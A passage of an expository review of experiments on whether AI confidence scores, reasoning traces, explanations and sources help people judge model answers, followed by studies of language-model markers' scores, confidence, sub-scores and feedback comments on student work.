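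An earlier experiment found the same pattern with a simpler kind of AI. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, asked 72 people to predict from census data whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. A well-calibrated classifier helped them, and some saw how many times out of ten it was right on similar cases. This information led people to trust the classifier more when its confidence was higher, but it did not improve their predictions. The participants saw almost the same data as the classifier. Some were also told the person's marital status, but leaving that out made a classifier only about one percentage point less accurate, so it gave them little to add.

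A reader can improve on a model's answers without being more accurate overall if they have information the model lacks. A doctor who recognizes eight of the 20 wrong answers at the 60% level, perhaps because she remembers the patients' histories, can raise the number of correct answers from 75 to 83. She can use the confidence scores to choose which answers to check, but she needs her own knowledge to find the mistakes.

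Readers without such knowledge can still use calibrated confidence if they can look up the answer or ask an expert. In the example, checking a random half of the answers would find an average of 12.5 of the 25 mistakes, while checking the answers given 60% confidence would find 20. Experiments that make people choose an answer on the spot don't test this use. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues could search the internet, and they did so more often when an answer contained a first-person hedge.

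*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a theoretical paper from 2023, proves that in some situations a rational person who combines an AI's calibrated confidence with their own judgment can never make the best decisions. "Rational" here means, roughly, that the person doesn't become less willing to act when they or the AI become more confident.

For example, suppose an AI gives each patient in a group a 60% chance of having a disease, and 60% of them have it. Half of the patients have an alarming symptom that both the AI and the doctor weigh too heavily. Of the patients with the symptom, 40% have the disease, and of those without it, 80% do. If treatment is worthwhile above 50%, the doctor should treat only the patients without the symptom, but she is less worried about them. The AI's confidence is calibrated over the whole group, but it doesn't help her correct this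 error because the AI also gives the symptom too much weight.

The paper shows that the problem disappears if the AI's confidence is also aligned with the person's own. Roughly, this means the outcome is at least as likely when both are more confident. In data from four tasks, people made better decisions where the AI's confidence was aligned with theirs, but four tasks are too few to rule out that other differences between the tasks explain this. According to *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* (2026), perfect alignment also lets the best way of combining the two judgments be learned more efficiently. To check for alignment, a developer needs records of how confident users were before they saw the AI's answer, which ordinary calibration tests don't collect.

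## Experiments that show people a model's explanations

A confidence score only indicates how far to trust an answer. An explanation also gives readers steps and facts to check, which might help them find a mistake, or it might just persuade them to accept the answer. Experiments can separate these effects by measuring how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones. Purely persuasive explanations raise both rates equally, while informative ones widen the gap between them.

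### Exam answers that readers can't check

Palod and colleagues also asked their participants to judge whether DeepSeek R1's answers to the entrance-exam problems were right. They chose people who could follow the problems but could rarely solve them. Each participant judged eight answers, four right and four wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. One group of 25 saw only the answers. Four other groups of 25 each saw the answers with either R1's raw reasoning trace, a summary of the trace, a post-hoc explanation that argued for the answer, or one that argued both for and against it.

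| Shown with the answer | Accepted, all answers | Accepted, right answers | Accepted, wrong answers | Accuracy of judgments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.3% | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Post-hoc explanation | 66.0% | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Summary of the trace | 58.5% | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Raw trace | 64.5% | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 57.3% | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

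(The last column doesn't follow exactly from the two before it, because the paper's own tables differ by up to about a point.)

In Palod and colleagues' experiment, traces raised acceptance of right answers by 14.6 points and left acceptance of wrong ones unchanged. The accuracy of people's judgments rose from 53.8% to 60.4%, as much as it did with arguments on both sides. Half the answers were right, so accepting more answers indiscriminately could not have improved accuracy. For traces, these results contradict the paper's conclusion that traces and post-hoc explanations are persuasive but not informative because they lead people to accept more answers whether or not the answers are right.

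"False trust", the paper's term for the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest (47.3%) in the group that saw no explanation, although the paper also states that traces and post-hoc explanations increased it. The criticism that explanations persuade people applies slightly more to post-hoc explanations. They were the only display that raised acceptance of wrong answers, though they raised acceptance of right answers much more.

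All of these differences are uncertain. Each group made about 200 judgments, so the difference in accuracy between two groups has a standard error of about 5 points, or more if each person's errors are correlated. The 6.6-point gain and the rise in acceptance from 57.3% to 66.0% could easily be due to chance, and the study reports no significance tests for its main results. It can't establish that traces inform readers, and it provides no evidence that they only persuade them.

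If the gain is real, participants may have taken a poor trace as a warning. When they found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly, because most of those answers were wrong. This explanation would fit the finding that models tend to write longer traces when they are wrong. However, participants rated each trace after judging the answer, so some may have called a trace unhelpful because they had already rejected its conclusion.

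Traces seemed to help when people didn't already know the answer. Among people who thought they might solve the problem given more time, accuracy was 61.7% with a trace and 47.4% with the answer alone. Among those who didn't know how to solve it, the figures were 58.9% and 46.7%.

### Law-exam questions and visual puzzles

Explanations had a much larger effect in an experiment reported in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Cohen, Feng and colleagues, 2026). Eighty university students answered ten hard logic questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. Every student saw ChatGPT-5's choice among the four options, which was right on six questions and wrong on four. The students were split into four groups of 20. One group saw only the model's choice, and the other three also saw additional information.

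| Shown with ChatGPT-5's choice | Accuracy | Agreed when it was right | Found the right option when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 48.5% | 62.5% | 27.5% |
| ChatGPT-5's stated confidence in each option | 47.0% | 55.0% | 35.0% |
| Explanation written by human experts | 55.5% | 68.3% | 36.2% |
| ChatGPT-5's explanation | 72.5% | 89.2% | 47.5% |

Only the students who saw ChatGPT-5's explanations scored above the model's 60%. They followed more of its right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones, so the explanations did more than persuade them to agree. The model's stated confidence didn't help, probably because it was often very high for a wrong option.

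Unusually, the prompt asked for one or two sentences on each of the four options, and students saw the result unedited. This probably mattered, because students could read a short account of the right option even when ChatGPT-5 chose a wrong one. An LSAT question also contains everything needed to answer it, so a careful reader can check each sentence of the explanation against the text.

The 24-point advantage over the group without explanations is too large to be due to a few able students. The questions are the weaker part of the design, because the correction rate of 47.5% comes from only four of them, and one or two revealing explanations could account for much of it. The paper also gives identical test statistics for accuracy and for corrections, which looks like a copying error.

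Explanations made no clear difference in a second task, in which students had to pick the missing panel of a visual pattern from eight candidates. Cohen and colleagues gave 100 students ten of these puzzles. Students working alone got 24.6% right. With an AI's choice they got between 53.5% and 60.5%, whether or not they also saw an explanation by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a heat map or a list of probabilities.

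Students with explanations agreed with 84.2% of the right choices but corrected only 16.2% of the wrong ones. Students with probabilities agreed with 75.8% of the right choices and corrected 37.5% of the wrong ones. The difference in corrections fell just short of statistical significance. Here the probabilities came from a network trained on such puzzles and were often spread over several options, so they gave students more reason to doubt a choice than ChatGPT-5's numbers did.

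In a smaller experiment, 27 students attempted the same kind of puzzle. They got 37.0% right alone, 49.8% after seeing the AI's choice and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. Their confidence hardly changed after they saw the choice, but rose from 3.61 to 3.81 on a five-point scale after they saw the explanation.

Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers can compare a verbal explanation with a verbal argument more easily than with a pattern of shapes. Their experiments can't confirm this, because the model, the style of explanation and the probabilities changed along with the task.

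People can find errors in written reasoning when the problem is easy enough and they know to look. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people GPT-5's reasoning about school arithmetic, factual questions and logic puzzles in six formats, and planted an error in some of the texts. Participants located the planted error 95.5% of the time with plain step-by-step reasoning. They located it 57.1% of the time with a plan followed by its execution, although this was the most popular format, the favorite of 26% of participants.

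The format with a plan also led to more false alarms on sound reasoning than plain steps (19.2% compared with 7.7%). Those percentages probably represent about five and two false alarms, so only the difference in locating errors deserves much weight.

### Persuasive explanations and narratives

Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, varied how persuasive the explanations were. Their 320 participants read a table of facts about a person and predicted either whether that person would pass a class or whether their income was above a threshold. They saw GPT-4o's prediction alone or with an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style. GPT-4o's predictions were correct about 70% of the time.

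The researchers preregistered the hypothesis that more persuasive explanations would raise reliance and lower accuracy. Accuracy didn't differ detectably between the groups. Reliance rose, but only the neutral explanations had a clearly significant effect. The extremely persuasive ones had a smaller effect and slowed people down. In an exploratory analysis, explanations raised reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones.

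One would expect this when an explanation only uses facts that the reader can already see. Nobody can check from a table whether eight hours of study a week outweigh two absences, so the explanation makes an argument without adding evidence for it.

Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026), in *Quality Without Usefulness*, studied narratives that a language model wrote about another program's forecasts of a French household's weekly electricity use. Each narrative described how much each input had contributed to the forecast. The readers were also language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1. The narratives did not detectably improve the readers' accuracy in four tasks, such as estimating the size of a forecast's error.

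In one of these tasks, the readers' average confidence was 3.81 out of 5 without a narrative, 3.95 with the right one and 3.90 with one written for a different week. The wrong narrative's effect was just short of significance, but it was not clearly smaller than the right one's. In a fifth task, Lukassen and colleagues corrupted the past consumption figures and asked whether the forecast was reliable. The narratives described the implausible figures as if they made sense, and readers flagged 15% of the corrupted cases with a narrative, compared with 30% without one.

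It is unclear whether human readers would do the same, because models can be poor substitutes for them. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (Shu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), people judged whether short texts came from a person or an AI. Each text came with a language model's list of features to look for. People were right 51.3% of the time, close to guessing, while a language model acting as a reader was right 76.4% of the time.

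### Training explanations on people's decisions

Shu and colleagues used 21,263 of these human decisions to build a program that predicts what a reader will decide after seeing a given text and explanation. They then trained a Qwen model to write explanations, with the reward

reward = log q

where q is the predicted probability that the reader decides correctly. Smaller terms in the training kept the explanations short and close to the original model's style.

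In a randomized experiment with 1,277 people, readers were right 50.2% of the time without an explanation, 51.2% with the untrained model's explanations and 63.8% with the trained model's. Training on the explanations that people preferred, or on the model's own accuracy, raised readers' accuracy by at most a few percentage points. When people guessed the party of a speaker in the US Congress, explanations from a trained model raised their accuracy from 50.7% to 61.7%.

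The trained explanations may have worked mainly by hinting at the answer. They list features to "look for" without stating the model's verdict, but for texts written by an AI, 81.4% of them pointed to features that readers associate with AI, compared with fewer than 40% under any other method. No group saw only the model's verdict, so the experiment doesn't show whether the explanations were more useful than a bare answer.

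### Sources, evidence and contradictions

Readers who can't judge an explanation from its text may be able to look up the facts. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight hard factual questions, each with two possible answers, and showed them a fictional model's answers. Half the answers were wrong. Each answer came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

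| Shown with the answer | Agreed, right answers | Agreed, wrong answers | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong, so people who saw no explanation or sources agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers and lowered it with wrong ones, so they improved accuracy more than explanations did.

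However, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. When Theta was wrong, those who clicked ended up with the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful anyway, and even they mostly stayed with the wrong answer.

Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, and none of those for right answers did. For example, Theta wrote that more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share roughly half. People still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers when the explanation was inconsistent, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The contradictions arose naturally and on only three questions, so differences between the questions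 may explain part of the gap.

People consulted evidence far more when it was easier to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) gave 208 people eight claims from fact-checking websites. Each claim came with an AI's verdict, the AI's certainty as a percentage and two documents that opened in the same window. Participants chose between using the verdict and doing more research. One group saw an explanation of the verdict, and another saw an explanation of the AI's uncertainty, such as a conflict between the documents. The control group saw only a restatement of the verdict and the percentage.

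Of the participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. They used 73.4% of the right verdicts and 35.7% of the wrong ones, a much wider gap than in either of the experiments where people judged answers without reading evidence. The type of explanation made no detectable difference to reliance, although people rated both real explanations as more helpful than the restatement. The real explanations also reduced how much people read, with 55% and 57% of those two groups opening everything, compared with 83% of the control group.

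In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, the thesis that includes this study, Sun (2026) distinguishes an explanation's utility (whether it helps people reach their goal) from its plausibility and faithfulness. In this experiment, the written explanations increased perceived helpfulness but did not measurably increase utility, probably because the documents already contained what people needed.

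### Why the results differ

Much of the disagreement between these experiments comes from how much participants could check. LSAT students could compare each explanation with the question, and the fact-checking participants could open the documents. People who saw a table of facts or a solution to a hard physics problem could check much less.

The share of right answers also affects how useful an explanation appears. Suppose people only accept or reject answers, and an explanation raises acceptance of right answers by r points and of wrong answers by w points. If a is the share of answers that are right, accuracy changes by

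a × r − (1 − a) × w

When half the model's answers are right, as in most of these experiments, an explanation that raises people's acceptance of both right and wrong answers by ten points doesn't change their accuracy. When the model is right 90% of the time, the same explanation adds eight points to accuracy, because people overrule the model less often. That doesn't make the explanation informative, since people could be right 90% of the time by accepting every answer without reading the explanations. With GPT-4o right about 70% of the time, as in the study of persuasive explanations, a five-point rise in both acceptance rates would add only two points to accuracy. Marusich and colleagues could easily have missed an effect that small.

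It may also matter whether an explanation argues one side or both, but the evidence is thinner. For the exam problems, the same model wrote both kinds of post-hoc explanation. Compared with one-sided explanations, two-sided ones lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11.1 points and of right answers by 6.3, so part of their effect was that they made people more cautious in general. If these differences held elsewhere, two-sided explanations would, like random hedges, improve judgments only with a fairly weak model, one that is right less than about 64% of the time. Similarly, in the fact-checking study, people who read about the AI's uncertainty used fewer wrong verdicts than those who read a case for the verdict (32.1% compared with 39.5%), but also fewer right ones (71.4% compared with 76.1%). Any of these differences could be due to chance.

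The LSAT explanations avoided this trade-off. Students who saw them accepted more right answers and corrected more wrong ones. But no group saw an explanation for only the option ChatGPT-5 had chosen, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from covering all four options.

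## Studies of scores, comments and confidence from AI markers

Some university staff have begun to mark students' work with language models. An AI marker can return a score, several sub-scores, a comment and a confidence value for each answer. In recent studies, the total scores agreed fairly well with teachers' marks on short answers, but less well on long assignments. The confidence values did little to show which marks were wrong, the sub-scores mostly repeated the total, and the comments rarely identified what a student had misunderstood.

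### How an AI marker works

The software builds a prompt from the question, the student's answer and marking guidance such as a sample answer or a rubric, which is a list of criteria for awarding marks. The prompt also lists the fields the model should fill in. For a question worth ten marks, the model might write a total of 6, sub-scores of 6 for content, 6 for reasoning and 7 for terminology, two sentences of comment and a confidence of 85%. A comment written after the score is a post-hoc explanation.

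Researchers usually treat a human mark as correct when they assess an AI's mark, but human markers often disagree. *Machine—human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments* (Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of a British psychology degree in which the correlation between two markers ranged from 0.47 to 0.93 across compulsory units. In another study, of university exam answers, it ranged from 0.47 to 0.72. When an AI and a teacher differ, the teacher may be wrong. It is unreasonable to expect an AI's marks to correlate at 0.95 with one teacher's if a second teacher's correlate at only 0.7.

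### Confidence in yes-or-no decisions

*When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (Vasquez Ferrer, Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested seven open models with 4 to 120 billion parameters. Each model read a question and a student's answer, and decided whether the answer satisfied the rubric, one rubric item at a time. The three datasets contained long chemistry answers (RiceChem), short science answers (SciEntsBank) and answers of about ten words on electronics (Beetle).

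The table compares stated confidence on a scale from 1 to 10, agreement among five runs, and the token probability of "yes" or "no", with results averaged over models and datasets.

| Kind of confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.166 | 0.223 | 0.61 |
| Sampling agreement | 0.229 | 0.241 | 0.56 |
| Token probability | 0.235 | 0.244 | 0.61 |

Stated confidence had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), and Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend it for deciding which marks to accept. But its advantage comes largely from its values being lower. All five runs agreed in 89.5% of cases, so sampling agreement averaged about 97%, while only about 74% of the decisions were right. That difference of 0.23 accounts for the whole ECE of sampling agreement. Stated confidence averaged at most about 91%, which is closer to 74% but still far too high.

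A program that gave every decision 74% confidence would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.74 × 0.26 = 0.19, better than any of the three measures. Even the best-calibrated model, gpt-oss-120b, had an average Brier score of 0.180 with its stated confidence, almost the same as the 0.181 it would have got by always stating its average accuracy on each dataset. Taken at face value, the confidence ratings were therefore of little use to a teacher who already knew how often the model was right.

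Neither stated confidence nor token probability separated right decisions from wrong ones well, and on average they performed equally. Among the four larger models, token probability had the higher AUROC on two of the three datasets. Sampling agreement did worst, partly because the samples were so often unanimous. Even if every split vote had led to a wrong decision, its AUROC would have been only about 0.70.

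Errors in the human marks can explain only a little of this. If one in ten marks were wrong at random, a true AUROC of about 0.67 would appear as 0.61.

### How many answers a model can mark alone

In selective grading, a school accepts the AI's marks when the AI's confidence is above a threshold and sends the rest to a person. The usual measure is the largest share of marks the school could accept while keeping errors among them below a limit.

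When stated confidence was used to choose which answers a model marked alone, with errors limited to 10%, the larger models could mark an average of 31.0% of SciEntsBank, 16.6% of Beetle and 3.8% of RiceChem. The averages for the smaller models were 9.4%, 3.4% and 0.5%. With a 5% limit, the best result Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found was 19.5%, for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on SciEntsBank. The best for gpt-oss-120b was 11.5%, which means it would make 115 of 1,000 decisions alone, about six of them wrong, and leave 885 to a person.

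Sampling agreement was almost useless for this purpose, with shares below 1% everywhere. Even when all samples agreed, the decision was wrong more than 10% of the time, and no stricter threshold is possible.

These limits also apply to single rubric items. RiceChem has 27 items for four questions, or about seven per question. If a marker had an independent 5% chance of error on each item, it would get all seven right for about 70% of answers (0.95⁷).

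Human marks on part of the work can improve these results considerably. In *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) used gpt-oss-20b, which Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues also tested, to mark 4,562 SciEntsBank answers. It marked 70.4% of them correctly. Cong and colleagues then recalibrated each kind of confidence using the human marks for a tenth of the answers. On the rest, the ECE was 0.029 for sampling agreement, 0.051 for stated confidence and 0.096 for token probability.

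Sampling agreement thus did better than stated confidence, the reverse of what Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues found with uncorrected scores. Recalibration probably explains much of the reversal, because it removes constant overconfidence, which was the main problem with sampling agreement. The studies also measured slightly different things, since Cong and colleagues estimated the chance that the student's answer was correct, while Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues measured confidence in the model's decision.

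Cong and colleagues then combined all three kinds of confidence with the answer's length and a measure of ambiguity. To measure ambiguity, they grouped answers with similar meanings and calculated the entropy of the human marks in each group, scaled so that it is 0 if people marked all the answers the same way and 1 if they accepted exactly half. An answer in a group with mixed marks is harder to mark, however confident the model is.

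When the researchers set aside the 40% of answers with the lowest combined confidence, accuracy on the rest rose from 70.4% to about 90%. People would have to mark 46% of all answers, including the tenth marked in advance, and about one in ten of the AI's remaining marks would still be wrong. Part of the improvement comes from human marks on similar answers, which the model never saw.

Raikote, Randl and colleagues (2026), in *CHiL(L)Grader*, went further and trained the marker itself, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, on answers that people had already marked. Their program reads the log probability z that the model assigns to each possible grade and converts it to a confidence:

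confidence in grade g = exp(z_g / T) / Σₕ exp(z_h / T)

The researchers choose T so that confidence matches accuracy on a set of marked answers. A higher T spreads confidence more evenly over the grades. If confidence in the likeliest grade is above a threshold, the program accepts that grade. Otherwise it sends the answer to a teacher and later trains the model on the teacher's correction. The experiments used the datasets' existing grades in place of a teacher's corrections.

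Raikote and colleagues used quadratic weighted kappa (QWK) to measure agreement. QWK is a form of Cohen's kappa that weights each disagreement by the square of its size. The program processed each dataset in batches, and the table shows results after at least one round of corrections.

| Answers | Share accepted | QWK, accepted grades | QWK, rejected grades |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-mining course | 35.1% | 0.882 | 0.535 |
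| Engineering, last batch, threshold 0.5 | 90.3% | 0.672 | 0.085 |
| Engineering, last batch, threshold 0.8 | 44.6% | 0.840 | 0.420 |
| School science, second batch | 36.1% | 0.764 | 0.253 |
| School science, third batch | 43.2% | 0.410 | 0.327 |
| School science, fourth batch | 47.5% | 0.715 | 0.501 |

The accepted grades were better than the rejected ones in every row, so confidence helped to sort them. But the paper overstates these results in its headline claim that the program marks 35% to 65% of answers across the three datasets with a QWK of at least 0.80. School science never reached 0.80, and the largest share accepted at that level was 44.6%.

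The best figure, 0.882, is based on 46 accepted answers. Of these, 89.1% were within one mark of the human grade, so about five were off by more. In the school science results, agreement on accepted grades fell from 0.764 in the second batch to 0.410 in the third, although the program accepted a larger share of the third. A school would need to keep checking some of the accepted marks to notice a fall like this.

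### Confidence in marks for whole assignments

Corsi and colleagues tested more capable models on a harder task. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash marked 761 psychology assignments from three British universities, most of them well over a thousand words long. Each model gave a mark out of 100 and a confidence rating from 0 to 100. The researchers tested whether confidence was informative on 153 of the assignments, which each model had marked under 27 different prompts.

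The last two columns of the table show how often the AI's mark was close to the human one on the other 608 assignments. British universities group marks into classes, such as 60–69 for an upper second and 70 or more for a first.

| Model | Average confidence | Most frequent confidence | Correlation of confidence with size of error | Within 3 marks | Same class |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60.1 | 62 (56% of replies) | −0.001 | 32.1% | 42.4% |
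| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.9 | 85 (47%) | 0.049 | 34.0% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 76.5 | 78 (39%) | 0.113 | 33.1% | 42.3% |

If confidence were informative, errors would be smaller when confidence was higher, so the correlation between the two would be negative. It was practically zero for Claude and slightly positive for the other two models. The paper reports the positive correlations as statistically significant, but they are weak evidence that high confidence signals a less accurate mark. Each model's roughly 4,100 ratings came from only 153 assignments, so they were far from independent, and even GPT-5.4's correlation accounts for only about 1% of the variation in error.

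Corsi and colleagues dropped the confidence ratings from their analysis, whereas Vasquez Ferrer and colleagues recommend using them. Much of this disagreement comes from their different metrics. The ECE measures calibration, while the correlation with error measures discrimination, and the two studies' results are closer on discrimination. If 74% of decisions are right and confidence is normally distributed, an AUROC of 0.61 corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.17 between confidence and correctness. One study therefore found a weak signal and the other found none.

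A yes-or-no decision is either right or wrong, but a mark on a scale can be nearly right, so it isn't clear what 76% confidence in a mark of 65 means. If only the human marker's exact mark counts as right, GPT-5.4 was right 16.4% of the time, and its average confidence was about 60 percentage points too high. If any mark in the same class counts, its confidence was about 34 percentage points too high. Corsi and colleagues' models were overconfident by either standard, but their calibration error depends on which standard is used.

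The studies also used different tasks and models. A model may be able to identify a ten-word answer as borderline for one rubric item, but an assignment's mark combines many judgments about argument, evidence and style. No study tested the same models on both tasks, so it is unclear how much of the difference in results comes from the models.

### Compressed marks and shared errors

All three AI models avoided the ends of the scale when marking these assignments, scoring weak ones too high and strong ones too low.

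| Human mark | Average difference of the AI mark |
|---|---|
| Below 50 | +11.6 |
| 50–59 | +2.9 |
| 60–64 | −1.7 |
| 65–69 | −3.9 |
| 70 and above | −11.9 |

Even a perfect marker would show some of this pattern. Some assignments got very low human marks partly because the marker was too harsh, so a fair second mark would be higher on average. But inconsistent human marking can't explain the size of the effect. When two assignments were ten points apart in human marks, the AI's marks differed by only 2.5 to 3 points. If a second human marker used the scale as widely as the first, the expected difference between that marker's two marks would be ten times the correlation between the markers. The correlations in the study of compulsory psychology units were 0.47 to 0.93, which gives a difference of 4.7 to 9.3 points.

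Compression may also help explain why confidence was uninformative. A model might easily recognize an outstanding essay, state high confidence and still give it 68 when the teacher gave it 80. Corsi and colleagues didn't test this explanation.

Attempts to widen the models' narrow range of marks did not improve accuracy. Some prompts included a warning that AI markers tend to avoid the extremes and an instruction to use the full scale, but this didn't make any of the three models more accurate. Stretching the marks afterwards restored their spread but magnified the errors in individual marks. For Claude, adding 3.9 points to every mark reduced the average error from 7.39 to 6.71 points, but stretching the marks as well raised it to 7.58.

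Checking whether a model repeats its marks would also have been a poor way for schools to find doubtful marks here. When the researchers had each model mark 165 assignments five times, between 86.7% and 99.4% of the assignments got the same class every time, depending on the model. Agreement would therefore have been near its maximum for most assignments, including those with large marking errors. These runs used a temperature of 0, which minimizes variation.

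Using several models didn't help much more. Averaging the three models' marks didn't reliably improve on the best single model. All three erred in the same direction on 63.4% of assignments, compared with the 18.8% expected if their errors had been independent. They agreed most closely with one another at Manchester Metropolitan University, where their marks were furthest from the human ones.

Some of these shared errors may come from the human marks. If a teacher gave 75 to an essay worth 65, three perfect AI markers would all seem to be ten points too low. Corsi and colleagues still found strong correlations between the models' errors, from 0.74 to 0.78, after adjusting for the human mark. But markers that agree on an essay's true quality would remain correlated after this adjustment, so it doesn't rule out human error. Only a second, independent human mark could separate human errors from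 errors the models share, and each assignment had only one.

The models also seem to reward style more than people do. Six measures of language, together with the university, explained 38.5% of the variation in the models' combined marks and 11.1% of the variation in human marks. Sentence complexity was related to the AI marks but had no detectable relation to the human marks.

### Why similar sub-scores say little

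Sub-scores should show a student where to improve. *Beyond Score Accuracy* (Zhao, Jiao and Xu, 2026) examined whether they do, using 3,041 answers to 50 computer science questions at a Spanish university. DeepSeek-V3.2, Qwen-flash and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had each marked the answers with the help of the teacher's ideal answer. The models gave sub-scores for coverage and accuracy, for reasoning, and for terminology, and indicated whether the student could apply the idea elsewhere.

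The models' totals correlated with the teacher's marks at 0.785 to 0.815, well above the results for psychology assignments. The answers were shorter and the models had an ideal answer for comparison, which probably helped. But correlation doesn't measure leniency. On a ten-point scale, Qwen averaged 1.28 points above the teacher, and DeepSeek averaged 0.55 points below.

The three main sub-scores correlated with one another at 0.82 to 0.99. Suppose two sub-scores have the same standard deviation s and a correlation of r. The standard deviation of the difference between them is then

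s × √(2(1 − r))

If s is 2 points and r is 0.99, this is about 0.3 points. A student would almost never see a difference of a full point between the two sub-scores, so the second adds almost nothing to the first. If the correlation is 0.82, this rises to 1.2 points, so a student could sometimes score noticeably higher in one area than another.

Zhao and colleagues also calculated how well each sub-score could be predicted from the other two. They report the variance inflation factor, 1 / (1 − R²), where R² is the share of a sub-score's variation that the other two explain. Qwen's factor for coverage was 44.6, so the other two sub-scores explained 97.8% of its variation. DeepSeek's factor for terminology was 3.4, or about 71% explained, so that sub-score contained some separate information. The teacher gave only a total and a comment, so it is unknown whether that information was accurate.

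Without human sub-scores, it is also hard to say whether the models are at fault. Students who cover more of the material may really reason better about it. Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a marker's overall impression influences every sub-score. Zhao and colleagues cite *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) for the finding that models agree with people more on overall scores than on separate criteria, which would fit a halo effect.

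But human sub-scores also overlap heavily. *Towards Self-Referential Analytic Assessment* (2026) found high correlations between human sub-scores and overall scores for second-language writing. When models gave only an overall score, it sometimes matched a human sub-score better than the models' direct scores for that aspect did. A high correlation with human sub-scores therefore doesn't prove that a model can tell the aspects apart. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a preregistered study of essay scoring, no model showed a stronger halo effect than the more affected human rater using the same scoring scheme. The study describes the question as still open.

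Overlapping sub-scores have little diagnostic value, whether a person or an AI gives them. When an AI marker gives three sub-scores, readers may mistake them for separate judgments.

### What the comments leave out

Zhao and colleagues also compared the models' comments with the teacher's. The ranges in the table cover the three models, and the last two columns include only answers that the teacher marked 0 to 2 out of 10.

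| Comment contains | Teacher, all answers | AI, all answers | Teacher, weakest answers | AI, weakest answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misconception | 15.0% | 4.8–7.4% | 31.5% | 5–7% |
| Praise | 63.7% | 78.1–87.1% | 22.6% | 47–57% |
| Suggestion for improvement | 15.8% | 74.6–92.0% | 3.3% | 60–77% |

The teacher named misconceptions about twice as often in comments on the weakest answers as in comments overall, while the models' rate hardly changed. The models mostly listed missing content and suggested additions. A student who has confused two concepts might therefore learn only that the answer should say more about one of them.

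These percentages come from a program that searched for keywords. The program counted a comment as naming a misconception if it contained a fragment such as "confus" or "incorrect". "Incorrect, see the ideal answer" could therefore count, while "You are treating the test as if it were the program" would not. Zhao and colleagues checked a sample by hand but report no error rate for the method.

Length also affects a keyword count. The teacher's comments averaged 59 words and the models' 23 to 28. If misconception keywords were equally likely at any point in a comment, then cutting the teacher's comments to 25 words would lower the rate from 15% to

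1 − 0.85^(25/59) = 7%

This is close to the models' rates, so length alone could explain the overall gap, but not the gap on the weakest answers, where the same calculation gives about 15% and the models reached only 5% to 7%. A student still isn't told about a misconception that was left out for brevity.

The tone of the models' comments also varied too little to warn students about bad answers. Zhao and colleagues measured tone with a program that scores text from −1 to 1 by adding up its positive and negative words. The teacher's comments averaged −0.07 for the weakest answers and 0.45 for the best. The models' comments averaged between 0.17 and 0.26 even for the weakest. Zhao and colleagues didn't test whether different instructions would change the tone or lead the models to look for misconceptions.

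Comments can also be wrong. Herklotz, Ippisch and Haensch (2025), in *Can We Trust LLMs as a Tutor for Our Students?*, checked 2,389 comments that GPT-4 had written for 70 students taking a mock statistics exam in Munich. Although GPT-4 had the instructor's solutions and scoring guidelines, 167 comments (7.0%) contained an error, or about 2.4 per student. The researchers defined errors broadly, counting single wrong words and bad translations, but they may have missed some because only one of them screened all the comments and another checked only those already flagged.

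The errors mostly affected students who needed help. An error appeared in 11.1% of comments on wrong answers, compared with 2.6% of comments on right answers.

Students could easily spot some of these errors. One question asked how much more people spend on vacations for each extra euro of household income. In ten comments, GPT-4 marked the correct answer of 0.3021 euros as wrong because the instructor's solution gave it as 30 cents. Other errors were much harder to notice. In a regression question, a variable recorded whether a household had any children, but 30 comments described it as the number of children. In 14 comments on another question, GPT-4 gave one valid formula for a statistic but explained the steps of a different one. Eight comments confused ordinal variables, whose categories have an order, with nominal ones, whose categories don't.

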